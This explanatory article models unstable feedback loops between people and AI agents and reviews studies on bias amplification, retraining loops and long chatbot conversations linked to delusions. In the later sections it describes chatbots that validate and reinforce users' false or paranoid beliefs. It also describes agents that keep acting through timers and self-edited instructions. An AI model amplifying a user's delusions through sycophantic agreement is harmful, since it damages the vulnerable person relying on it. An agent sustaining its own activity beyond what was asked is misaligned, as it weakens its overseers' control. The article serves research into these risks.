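# Unstable feedback loops between AI agents and people in lasting social settings

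## How people and AI agents form feedback loops, and when the loops are unstable

People now share chat servers, social networks and weeks-long conversations with AI systems that keep notes, use tools and send messages of their own. Each side's output becomes part of the other side's input, and the exchange can settle down or amplify itself. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe someone who asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. The assistant acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible reading of what happened, and a reviewer who saw only that reply would find nothing wrong. Some days later the person asks again. By now the assistant has a record of which explanations this person accepts, so its new answer fits the person's account more closely than the old one. Li and colleagues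 argue that a reviewer could not tell from any single reply which way the conversation was heading. They offer this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it happens in every system.

An AI agent is a language model with tools, memory and communication channels, so that it can act over many steps. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. Surrounding software turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. This cycle is already a kind of feedback loop between the agent and its tools. On a chat server or a social network, the outcome also includes what people did in response to the agent.

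Researchers disagree about how much independence the word "agent" implies. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth et al., 2026) reserves it for models that have lasting memory, a common pool of tools and skills, and the capacity to act unprompted or to ignore a prompt. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) requires only that the system can plan and act toward a goal over several iterations. The looser definition is more useful for studying feedback, because an agent that responds only when prompted can still form a loop with anyone who keeps prompting it.

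A persistent social environment is a setting that people and agents share, where messages, memories and reputations carry over from one exchange to the next. In a feedback loop, a participant's output affects others, whose responses affect that participant's later output. In control engineering, loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small disturbance, and damping is any influence that shrinks the disturbance on its way round. If the gain exceeds one, the loop is unstable, and a small disturbance grows until something limits it. In the example above, the disturbance is a little extra suspicion. A friend or an assistant can damp it by suggesting a kinder explanation, and ordinary forgetting also damps it.

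### Where a loop keeps its past

A loop needs somewhere to keep what happened last time, and in these settings there are four main places.

Earlier remarks affect an AI agent's replies most directly through the current conversation. A language model reads the preceding text each time it replies, so a remark from an hour ago still affects the next answer. When the text grows too long for the model to take in, the software typically replaces the older part with a summary, and anything the summary leaves out no longer affects the replies.

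An agent writes memory files for itself and reads them again in later sessions. Li and colleagues list memory among the features that plausibly tighten the feedback loop between a person and an assistant. They call this a hypothesis about design, since nobody has yet compared the size of the effect with that of a social media feed. They also point out that memory preserves mistaken assumptions in the same way as useful preferences.

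The shared environment also records past activity in posts, votes and prices. Biologists use the word stigmergy for coordination through traces that organisms leave in their surroundings, and Najarro and colleagues connect it with agents that read and update shared notes and files. This coordination doesn't require any participant to remember the past. For example, a person or AI agent new to a thread sees the vote count and a hostile comment, and may respond to both without knowing how they came about.

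The last of the four is what people believe and how they have learned to behave. Li and colleagues draw on media research in which people choose content partly based on their existing views, the content shifts those views slightly, and the shifted views guide the next choice. They also cite a finding that users became more likely to express moral outrage again after others approved of their earlier expressions of it. That finding covers half of the loop, the environment's effect on the person. The same researchers stress that other experiences can weaken such a spiral and that it does not always escalate.

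Retraining is a fifth store, usually slower than the others. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) defines the human-AI feedback loop as one in which users' choices become training data and the retrained system then shapes their next choices.

The stores are separate, so correcting one can leave the others unchanged. Shapira and colleagues watched an agent delete people's names from its memory files while the names remained in the conversation it was still reading. The reverse happens when someone closes a chat and assumes the matter is over, but the agent has a note of it on disk and the person still believes what was said.

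### How OpenClaw lets an agent carry on

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging channels, memory, tools and a scheduler. Shapira and colleagues used it for a trial on Discord, a group-chat service, and described the February 2026 version in detail. OpenClaw is a working example of how an agent can continue an activity without a new request.

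OpenClaw stores the agent's memory as plain text, and according to its *Memory overview*, the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk". One file holds the user's preferences and relationships, another holds long-term facts and decisions, and dated files hold daily notes. An optional diary is available for people to review. At the start of a session, the software loads the preferences and long-term files into the text that the model reads. Just before summarising a long conversation, the software also gives the agent a silent turn and reminds it to save anything important. The agent therefore strongly influences what its later sessions contain. In the February version, it could even rewrite its own operating instructions, which the software placed before the model on every turn. If the agent notes on Monday that its owner distrusts a colleague, Tuesday's session starts with that note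 as background, and the note may not record how tentative the owner's remark was.

The other half of the mechanism was the heartbeat, a timer that wakes an agent at set intervals to check for messages or tasks. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour with some ways of signing in. When the timer fired, the software sent the model a standard message telling it to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discarded. The checklist was an ordinary file, and the agent could edit it if the owner asked it to or added a standing instruction to do so in the heartbeat message. With that instruction in place, the agent can continue the loop without anyone else. It writes an item, reads it when the timer fires half an hour later, acts on it, and writes down what to do next.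 At the default setting, this cycle can repeat up to 48 times a day.

The designers also added damping. The standard message told the agent not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, and the software skipped the run if the checklist was empty. By November 2026, OpenClaw had replaced heartbeats with ordinary scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a default job, "Proactive check", that still runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation and reports to the owner, but now waits until the agent is idle. Each job has a private scratchpad that the agent can read and update during the run. The migration also removed the filter against duplicate messages, so people can now receive repeated updates that the earlier software would have blocked.

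The process that adds to long-term memory can both amplify and damp feedback. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a job that, by default, runs every night at 3 a.m. and promotes some short-term notes into the long-term file. It gives each candidate note a weighted score, in which 0.24 depends on how often the note has come up, 0.15 on how many different queries have retrieved it, and 0.10 on its recurrence over several days. Nearly half of the score therefore depends on how much the note has already been in use. Once promoted, the note is shown to the model at the start of later sessions, so it can come up even more often.

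To guard against this, the software strips out text that it has marked as recalled, so that the agent cannot learn a memory a second time by repeating it. It also bars notes from untrusted sources and keeps scheduled runs out of the pool of transcripts. These safeguards are sensible, but a loop can still form through the owner. Suppose the agent tells its owner something doubtful, and the owner comes to believe it and says it back in different words. A marker on recalled text would not catch this, because the owner's message is new text from a trusted person.

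The design permits all this, but the agents that Shapira and colleagues observed very rarely used the timers to pursue anything on their own, even when told to act autonomously. People initiated most of the agents' actions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, which may partly explain the pattern, but it continued after the researchers upgraded the software mid-trial.

### A linear model of one person and one agent

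A pair of equations shows how two parties who would each calm down alone can fail to calm down together. Let h be the person's state, say suspicion of a colleague, and let m be the agent's, say how far its replies lean the same way. Measure both from the level at which that party would come to rest alone. One round later the new values are

h' = a·h + b·m

m' = c·h + a·m

Here a is the share of its own state that each party carries over, b is how strongly the agent influences the person, and c is how strongly the person influences the agent. The values used from here on are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from an experiment.

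Finding the gain starts with a disturbance that keeps its proportions from one round to the next and changes only in size, by a factor λ. Such a disturbance satisfies (λ − a)·h = b·m and (λ − a)·m = c·h. Multiplying the two equations together and cancelling h·m gives (λ − a)² = bc, so the two possible factors, the eigenvalues of the system, are a + √(bc) and a − √(bc). The larger one determines whether disturbances grow or shrink in the long run, and it is the loop gain if one round counts as one trip around the loop.

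With a = 0.5, a disturbance to either party alone halves every round. When the two are coupled with b = c = 0.4, the gain is 0.9, so the disturbance still dies away but takes ln 2 / −ln 0.9, or about 6.6 rounds, to halve. With b = c = 0.6, the gain is 1.1 and the disturbance doubles about every 7.3 rounds, even though each party would still behave the same way alone. If the person starts at 1 and the agent at 0, the person's state changes as follows.

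| Round | Person's state, b = c = 0.4 | Person's state, b = c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 3.36 |

After one round the two columns are identical, because the agent started at zero and had nothing to send back. In the unstable case, the person's suspicion does not pass its starting level until the eighth round. Someone who checked after three or four rounds would find the person less suspicious than at the start.

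The loop is stable when bc is less than (1 − a)², which is 0.25 in this example. For a given a, stability depends only on the product of the two influences. If either is zero, there is no loop and the gain equals a, no matter how strong the other influence is. With a very impressionable person (b = 0.9) and an agent that bends only a little (c = 0.2), the gain is 0.92. Suppose the agent becomes more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with the user or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, so that c rises to 0.4. The gain then rises to 1.1 and the loop becomes unstable, even though the person is the same.

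Memory affects stability through a, the share of its state that each party carries over. If this share is p for the person and q for the agent, the condition for stability becomes bc < (1 − p)(1 − q). The stable pair above had b = c = 0.4 and p = q = 0.5. If the agent acquires a memory file that raises q to 0.8, the right side falls from 0.25 to 0.10, below the 0.16 on the left, and the gain rises from 0.9 to about 1.08. The pair becomes unstable because the agent forgets less, even though the agent is no more agreeable than before and the person is no more impressionable.

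The signs of b and c also matter. If both are negative, each party moves away from the other, but the product is still positive, so the gain is the same as for two parties who agree. If the loop is unstable, the distance between them grows, so the equations can describe a quarrel as well as a shared delusion. If only one is negative, one party follows while the other pushes back, and the disturbance swings from side to side. With a = 0.5 and strengths of 0.6, it shrinks to about 0.78 of its size each round, whereas it would grow if b and c had the same sign.

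*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components. The linear model partly fits this definition. Tests of the person alone, or of the agent alone, would measure a and show no problem, but anyone who also knew the couplings, b and c, could predict the instability.

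### One person and several agents

Suppose one person talks to n agents. Each agent responds to the person but not to the other agents, and the agents' influences on the person add up. If M is the sum of the agents' states, the person's equation becomes h' = a·h + b·M, and adding the agents' equations gives M' = n·c·h + a·M. This is the earlier system with nc in place of c, so the gain is a + √(nbc).

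If a = 0.5 and b = c = 0.2, one agent gives a gain of 0.70, which is comfortably stable. Six agents give 0.99 and seven give 1.03, so the seventh makes the system unstable even though it is no different from the other six. The change is easy to miss near the threshold. After twenty rounds, a disturbance shrinks to about 82 per cent of its original size with six agents and grows to about 178 per cent with seven.

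This result assumes that the agents' influences add together. Seven agents that agree with a person may sway them more than one would, but probably not seven times more. If the person instead splits a fixed amount of attention among n agents, each agent's influence is b/n, the n cancels, and the gain stays at 0.70 for any number of agents. Real cases presumably fall between these two. If the agents also reinforce one another, the gain would be higher than the formula predicts.

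Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover. If seven companies each supplied one of these agents, every company could test its own product with one user, correctly report that the exchange settles, and still miss the problem.

### What the linear model leaves out

Real disturbances eventually level off, or saturate, because people get tired, platforms limit posting, and a person cannot become more than entirely certain. The equations leave this out, so in them an unstable disturbance grows forever. A simple way to include saturation is to pass each new value through the function tanh, which hardly alters small numbers and never exceeds 1. With b = c = 0.6, a small shared disturbance then grows at first by a factor of nearly 1.1 each round, slows, and stops at about 0.50. A disturbance in the opposite direction stops at about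 −0.50. The system now has several resting points, and a chance event early on can determine which one it reaches.

A feedback loop can also have more than one stable state. It may return to calm after every small disturbance but settle into a very different state after a large one. Such a loop would look safe in a linear model, which describes only behaviour near the calm state, where the gain is below one.

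Delay has two effects, depending on the signs. If the parties reinforce each other, a late response slows growth without moving the threshold. For example, when the agent responds to the person's state one round late, the gain drops from 1.1 to about 1.08. If one party pushes back against the other, a delayed correction can arrive after the problem has passed, push the wrong way, and create a new disturbance. When one side of the swinging pair works from information four rounds older than usual, the pair's gain rises from 0.78 to about 1.01, so the swings grow instead of shrinking.

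The model also holds attention fixed, but attention changes. When someone goes to bed, b and c drop to zero for the night. A quarrel that draws a crowd raises both and adds participants. A gain estimated on a quiet afternoon may therefore be a poor predictor of the gain on the same server during an argument. Persistent stores complicate this further, because the agent's notes and the posts are still there when the person wakes.

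### Growth, persistence and common reaction

A feedback loop can keep going without growing, and the two are easily confused. Two of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied were instructed to answer each other, and they kept exchanging messages for at least nine days. This shows that the loop persisted, but it would count as growing only if something such as the length of the messages or the strength of a claim increased from round to round. The running total of messages isn't evidence of growth, because it rises in any exchange that continues. In the model, a steady push can sustain a loop without making it grow indefinitely. Suppose an agent's state follows m' = 0.5·m + 1, where the 1 stands for a timer or a standing instruction that arrives every round. The state climbs at first, which can look like the start of a runaway, then levels off at 2 and stays there as long as the pushes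 continue. If they stop, the state halves every round.

It may be hard to see what is keeping a loop going. In an earlier incident on the same server, an owner shut down an agent that seemed stuck in an endless exchange with another. Shapira and colleagues later found that a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt the agents to write more.

In a common reaction, many agents may change course together because they all received the same news, or because they run on the same model and read the same post in the same way. They need not have influenced one another. Pedreschi and colleagues mention navigation services that give each driver a sensible route and so send too many drivers down the same roads. The drivers have not copied one another, and a loop forms only if the resulting jam changes the next round of suggestions. In the model, agents that share an outside signal and have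 no ties to each other all settle at the same level of activity, however many there are. Total activity still depends on the number of agents, so a chart of it can rise steeply without feedback.

The best way to tell the cases apart is to stop the outside cause and see whether the activity continues. A growing loop continues without its trigger, while a shared reaction to an outside signal fades once the signal ends, and an exchange that depends on a timer fades once somebody switches the timer off. Few people can run this test on a live platform. The alternative is to estimate growth statistically from recorded activity.

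### Instability and harm

An unstable loop can amplify good things as well as bad ones. A student and a tutor can raise each other's effort, and a joke or a joint project can spread in the same way as a rumour. Li and colleagues note that repetition can strengthen learning, and they cite studies in which people who used AI companions over a week felt less lonely for a while after using them. They argue that anyone who calls a trajectory harmful has to name the adverse outcome and examine how it relates to the use of the AI. Darius and colleagues add that a system can produce a bad result even if each component behaves well, or a good result even if each behaves badly, so the judgement has to refer to the purpose of the whole system.

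A stable loop can also do lasting damage. In the earlier pair with a gain of 0.9, suppose the agent's memory file contains a false note that adds 1 to the agent's state every round. Alone, the agent would settle at 2. Coupled to the person, it settles at about 5.6, and the person, who never read the file, settles at about 4.4. A test for growth would miss the error because both states then stay constant, and the false belief would last as long as the note did. Weakening the coupling would shrink the error in the person, but only deleting the note would remove it from the agent.

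## Experiments in which an AI learns people's bias and returns it

The linear model used invented numbers. In experiments with 1,401 participants in total, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured how a real bias passes from people to an algorithm and then to other people. They published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

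### From people to an algorithm and back

In the main task, participants saw twelve faces for half a second and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended sad and happy photographs of the same person in fifty steps, so each set of faces had a correct answer. Half the sets were more sad, so an unbiased person would answer "more sad" half the time.

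Fifty people judged 100 sets each and answered "more sad" 53.1 per cent of the time, a bias of about three percentage points. The rate fell from 56.7 per cent in the first block of trials to 51.9 per cent after that.

The researchers used these 5,000 judgements to train a convolutional neural network, an image-recognition program that learns from labelled examples. The network classified 65.3 per cent of 300 new sets as "more sad", so the bias had grown from three percentage points to fifteen. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it classified 96 per cent of new sets correctly and had almost no bias.

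Fifty new people first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more sets with the biased network. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the first answer. In the first block of 50 sets, 50.7 per cent of these answers were "more sad". The share rose to 61.4 per cent in the last block and averaged 56.3 per cent over all six. People gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same set, so they can't have been copying it and must have learned the network's general bias.

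A parallel chain used people in place of the network. Its middle group watched the original participants' answers to 100 sets and then judged ten new ones. They answered "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, not reliably different from the original 53.1. The people who saw this group's answers did not become more biased. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the network's answers were biased by fifteen points and the middle group's by only five. Glickman and Sharot ran two more groups with false labels to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of knowing their source.

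| Real source of the answers | Label participants saw | "More sad" answers, first to last block | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | Person | 51.5% on average, no trend | 11.3% |

When people disagreed with an answer, the label saying whether it came from an AI or a person had the most influence on whether they changed their own. They did so about a third of the time when they thought they were facing an AI, whoever had produced the answer. People learned more bias overall from the network's answers, and their bias grew faster from block to block when the answers were labelled as an AI's.

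### Why the bias grew on the way round

The network exaggerated the bias because it was rewarded for accuracy on noisy data. The participants' judgements were right only 63 per cent of the time, so the pictures often gave the network little help in predicting them. In the extreme case, the labels would be unrelated to the faces, but 53 per cent of them would be "more sad". Answering "more sad" at random 53 per cent of the time would match the labels about 50.2 per cent of the time (0.53² + 0.47²), while always answering "more sad" would match them 53 per cent of the time. A system that maximises accuracy would therefore answer "more sad" every time.

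Glickman and Sharot tested when a network amplifies the bias in its training labels. They trained the network on random labels with a three-point bias towards "more sad", and it classified every test set as more sad. When they trained it on correct labels with 3 per cent switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at three points. So a network does not amplify every bias in its data. It amplified the bias in the random labels because those labels were inconsistent as well as biased.

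The second cause is that people gave extra weight to answers from an AI. Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants thought the AI was better at the task, which would make learning from it reasonable. They also point out that a trained algorithm is less erratic than a person, so its bias is easier to learn.

### Accurate algorithms and an image generator

The same willingness to learn can help people. In another task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked with three algorithms that the researchers wrote by hand. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one was erratic but no further from the truth on average than the biased one. Again, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's.

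People's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 after they worked with the accurate algorithm. Their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7 after they worked with the biased one. In a follow-up, two groups of fifty people spent five blocks with a single algorithm, and both effects were larger and kept growing. People with the accurate algorithm cut their error by about 3.6 points, and people with the biased algorithm gained a bias of about 5 points, which was a fifth of the algorithm's own bias.

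Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both. This makes damping less likely, because people who do not notice an influence have no particular reason to resist it.

The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that makes images from written descriptions. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Fifty people repeatedly chose, from six faces of different races and sexes, the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2 per cent afterwards, though each set of three pictures was on screen for only a second and a half. In a control group of fifty who looked at abstract fractal patterns instead, the figure went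 from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The shift is clear, although this task, unlike the earlier task with faces, has no correct answer.

### How much of the loop these experiments closed

The face experiment follows a bias through one pass, from people to a network to other people. The last group's answers shifted by 6.4 points on average, compared with an original bias of 3.1, so the rough gain for that pass was about two. In the final block it was nearly four. If every later pass multiplied the bias like this, the loop would be unstable.

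Nobody trained a second network on the last group's judgements, so later rounds of the loop are untested. The ratio could not stay at two or four for long, because the share of "more sad" answers cannot exceed 100 per cent. It might also drop sooner, if the learned bias fades. People's initial bias faded with practice whenever they worked alone, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts once the AI is gone. If it fades before anyone collects new training data, much of it never gets back to the algorithm.

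The network's answers were fixed in advance and did not respond to the people working beside it, so that part of the experiment measured only the network's influence on people. The systems in these experiments were a convolutional network, three hand-written rules and an image generator, not language-model agents. An agent that remembers a user could adapt to that user within the same conversation, which would close the feedback loop much faster. It could also explain itself or argue back, and the face experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

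*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which participants adopted a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. This resistance may stop a bias from growing without limit, but it does little while the bias is still small. The article also argues that biased decisions become training data for the next model, so that each generation is worse than the last, but it does not measure this effect.

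### When a model's outputs enter its training data

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) examines what keeps bias bounded when each new model learns partly from the previous model's outputs. The models were small even for 2023, but the reasoning does not depend on model size.

In one thought experiment, a collection of photographs of female health workers has twice as many labelled "nurse" as "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always chooses the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse". If the pictures it labels come to make up half the collection, the share of nurses rises from 67 to 83 per cent. A model that instead assigns "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time leaves the share at 67 per cent. Glickman and Sharot's network behaved like the first model.

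Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the model's bias stays close to the bias of its data. Let ε be the largest gap between the two, and let f be the share of new data that people label themselves, with no added bias. The model labels the rest. In the long run, the data's extra bias is (1 − f) times the model's extra bias, x, because the human-labelled share adds none. The model can then add up to ε of its own, so in the worst case

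x = ε + (1 − f)·x, which gives x = ε/f.

This is the bound that Taori and Hashimoto prove, in simpler notation. If people label half the new data, the extra bias cannot exceed 2ε, however many times someone retrains the model. If people label a fifth, the limit is 5ε. With no human labels, f is zero and there is no limit. Fresh human data damp this loop, and faithfulness determines how much bias each new model can add. The proof also requires that the gap does not widen as the dataset grows.

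Their three experiments show how much the size of that push matters. In each, they retrained a model on a growing dataset, and the model supplied either half or four-fifths of the new labels.

In the mildest case, the model sorted small images, half of which showed dogs. After about 90 rounds in which the model supplied four-fifths of the new labels, the share of images it labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also improved because the dataset had grown, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the system was working well.

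The second experiment used photographs of activities such as cooking. In activities with a female majority, women made up 70 per cent of the labels, but the first model predicted a woman about 90 per cent of the time. This initial gap was so large that the bound ruled out almost no outcome. After 16 rounds, the model predicted a woman 97 per cent of the time, and even when people supplied half of the new labels, the share reached 95 per cent. In activities with a male majority, the model came to predict men more often.

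The third experiment used GPT-2 small, an early language model, to complete sentences. The researchers counted quotation marks as a crude sign of repetitive text. Human continuations contained 0.1 on average. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, the model's average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, while with sampling it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The beam-search result exceeded the theoretical bound, which does not cover beam search because its conditions are not met. Toxic language was rarer in the model's text than in the human text to begin with, and beam search made it rarer still. The loop therefore widened the existing gap on both measures, including the gap in toxic language, which most people would welcome.

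Taori and Hashimoto stabilised beam search by overtraining the model until it fitted its training text very closely, which made its output resemble sampled text. The final count of quotation marks dropped from 5.7 to 0.8. But the text was less coherent, and the model reproduced memorised passages more than twice as often.

All of this assumes that people's own labels stay the same forever, which is exactly what the face experiment puts in doubt. Suppose people absorb a share s of the model's extra bias before they label anything. The human labels then carry a bias of s·x, and the equation becomes

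x = ε + (1 − f)·x + f·s·x, which gives x = ε/(f·(1 − s)).

In the last block of the face task, people's bias was about three-quarters of the network's. If people label a fifth of new data, setting s = 0.75 raises the limit from 5ε to 20ε. This calculation combines two unrelated experiments, so it is an illustration and not a forecast. It does show that the simple bound is fragile, because counting human-labelled examples overstates the damping if the people who label them have been learning from the model.

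There is little evidence of such learning outside the laboratory. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the biases of human forecasters with those of language models across different categories of question. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. If forecasters had been absorbing the models' biases, the patterns should have become more similar. The types of question may have changed between the two periods, so the drop is only weak evidence against the loop. The high early correlation suggests that the models inherited their biases from human writing. The paper still raises the concern that damping could be lost, because a forecaster who might have corrected a mistake alone could instead consult a model that makes the same mistake, and feel confirmed.

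### A model of AI content in a social network

Most people who meet AI-generated content also pass information to each other. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, add this step to the retraining loop. In their model, each person has a distortion, which measures how far that person's beliefs are from the truth, and the AI has a distortion q. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions that is zero when they agree. Five parameters control what happens in each round:

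- α is the factor by which repetition, resharing and ranking magnify distortions that people pass to each other.
- μ is the share of people's information that comes from the AI.
- δ is the share of distortion that people remove by checking or forgetting.
- κ is the share of the AI's distortion that a regulator filters out before people see it.
- γ is the weight of the AI's earlier state when it retrains. The remaining 1 − γ goes to the current average distortion in society.

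With n people, this makes n + 1 equations, but two are enough to describe the long run. Everyone in the network can eventually influence everyone else, so repeated sharing evens out the differences between people until they are negligible next to the average. The AI does not react to those differences either, because it trains only on the average and, in the model, adds the same distortion to everyone. If e is the average distortion in society, the values one round later are

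e' = u·e + v·q

q' = (1 − γ)·e + γ·q

where u = α(1 − μ)(1 − δ) is the distortion that survives being passed between people, and v = μ(1 − δ)(1 − κ) is the distortion that arrives from the AI.

This has the same form as the pair of equations for one person and one agent. Its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is the loop gain. Bos and Bosi show that distortions die out from any starting point exactly when the spectral radius is below one. At the boundary, where it equals one, the equations require (1 − u)(1 − γ) = v(1 − γ). The retraining term cancels, leaving a simple condition for stability:

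u + v < 1.

The system is stable if society, starting with the same amount of distortion as the AI, has less after one round. The speed of retraining affects how quickly distortions grow or fade, but not whether they grow or fade.

In Bos and Bosi's model, adding AI cannot make a human network unstable if it is stable alone. In their stability condition, u + v is a weighted average of α(1 − δ), the gain of the human network alone, and (1 − δ)(1 − κ), which is always below one, so it can exceed one only if the human network's gain does. A network that is stable without AI therefore needs no filtering to stay stable, however much people use AI. This does not support Bos and Bosi's conclusion that a society with such a network needs stronger filtering as it relies more on AI. If the human network is already unstable, greater reliance on AI lowers the filtering required, because it replaces some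 of the human sharing that was magnifying the errors.

The AI can still make distortions last longer, because it loses old errors slowly and keeps returning them to people. With α = 1.3 and δ = 0.3, again chosen for easy arithmetic, the gain without AI is 0.91, and a distortion halves in about 7 rounds. If half of people's information comes from an unfiltered AI with γ = 0.9, the gain is 0.97 and halving takes about 21 rounds.

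In an extension, Bos and Bosi include a more plausible way for AI to cause instability. People choose how much effort to put into checking, and they check less as AI content becomes more common or more distorted. If δ falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the example above, u + v is 1.035 and distortions grow. The AI causes this growth by weakening the human network's damping. However, the extension assumes this drop in checking and does not derive it from data on how people behave.

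The most important result, that errors can grow at all, depends on the amplification factor α. In the derivation that Bos and Bosi sketch, people average each other's beliefs, and averaging can't make the group's distortion larger than that of its most mistaken source. α enters only in the last step, to represent virality and ranking. It may well exceed one on some platforms, but nobody has measured it for this model. The equations also describe only small distortions near the truth, and they treat different people's errors as largely unrelated, which is a questionable assumption when everyone in the model consults the same AI.

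*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model without amplification. Each person's new belief is a weighted average of other people's beliefs and the AI's output, and the AI's new output is a weighted average of its old output and people's beliefs. Averaging keeps beliefs and outputs within their starting range, and everyone ends up agreeing. The danger is that they agree on the wrong thing. The researchers measure this error as the gap between the final consensus and the average of everyone's original private information.

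The speed of retraining cancelled out of Bos and Bosi's condition, but it is decisive in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. They prove that, if retraining is fast enough, no range of training weights reliably improves learning, compared with having no AI, across the different networks the AI might face. If retraining is slow enough, such a range exists. The difference arises because an AI that retrains quickly mostly absorbs beliefs that its own earlier output and the largest social group have already shaped. Separate AIs trained on particular communities or topics do better than a single global one, and they improve learning even when they retrain quickly, because an error about one topic doesn't automatically spread to the rest.

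## Long chatbot conversations in which false beliefs grew

The transcript of a conversation between one person and one chatbot records everything they exchanged, whereas a social network has too many channels for anyone to measure them all. Some people who became delusional during long chatbot conversations have given researchers their transcripts, so these conversations are among the few feedback loops between people and AI that anyone has tried to measure outside a laboratory.

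### The mutual-reinforcement account

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe a user who brings a troubling idea to a chatbot. The chatbot was trained on ratings from people, who like agreement, so it validates the idea. The user becomes more convinced and writes messages that take the idea for granted. Those messages become part of the conversation the chatbot responds to, and it validates the idea further. Two of the researchers had seen similar patterns in their own patients at UK clinics. The researchers say that much of their proposal is speculative and that nobody knows how common the pattern is.

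Folie à deux is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) calls the comparison with chatbot conversations "more figurative than accurate", because in the classic cases a person with psychosis passed a delusion to a close companion, and a chatbot does not have psychosis. The objection to the name is fair, but the feedback loop can occur without the chatbot having psychosis.

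To illustrate the loop, Dohnány and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play the user and the chatbot in 300 short conversations about an upsetting event at work. Each began with the user saying that their team had not invited them to lunch. Another copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The chatbot's paranoia predicted the user's in the next message with a coefficient of 0.374, and the user's predicted the chatbot's with a coefficient of 0.450. In the linear model of one person and one agent, these influences would give a gain of a + 0.41, where a is the share of its own state that each party carries over each round and 0.41 is the square root of 0.374 × 0.450. Paranoia would grow without limit only if a were greater than 0.59. The simulated users were instructed to play paranoid characters, so the result is better evidence of how the model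 responds to paranoia than of how people do.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same loop in 390,447 real messages from 19 people. The researchers reached them through journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI chatbots have harmed them. A companion analysis, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), reports that the 4,761 conversations had a median length of only 14 messages, but some people exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

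Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so we can't use their sample to estimate how often long conversations go wrong, though it can help explain how they do. About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers had a language model label each one. A message counted as delusional if its writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and hypothetical remarks did not count. The model labelled 15.3 per cent of people's messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages as delusional.

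The labels were often wrong. When three people judged a sample of messages, the majority agreed with 75 per cent of the "delusional" labels on chatbot messages and 67 per cent of those on people's messages. The labeller also missed about a fifth of the messages that the majority considered delusional. The judges often disagreed with each other too, which is understandable because they had to decide from four messages whether a mystical remark was sincere.

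### How long each message's influence lasts

Mehta and colleagues treat each delusional message as a push that makes later delusional messages more likely and then fades. A push can travel from the person to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the person, or from either party to that party's own later messages. On each of these four paths, a running total z changes whenever the receiving party takes a turn:

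z' = e^(−λ)·(z + u)

Here u is the number of delusional messages the sender has added since the receiver's last turn, and λ sets how fast their influence fades. The model multiplies z by a strength, β, and adds the result to the log-odds that the receiver's message is delusional. These log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that the message is delusional divided by the chance that it is not. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds.

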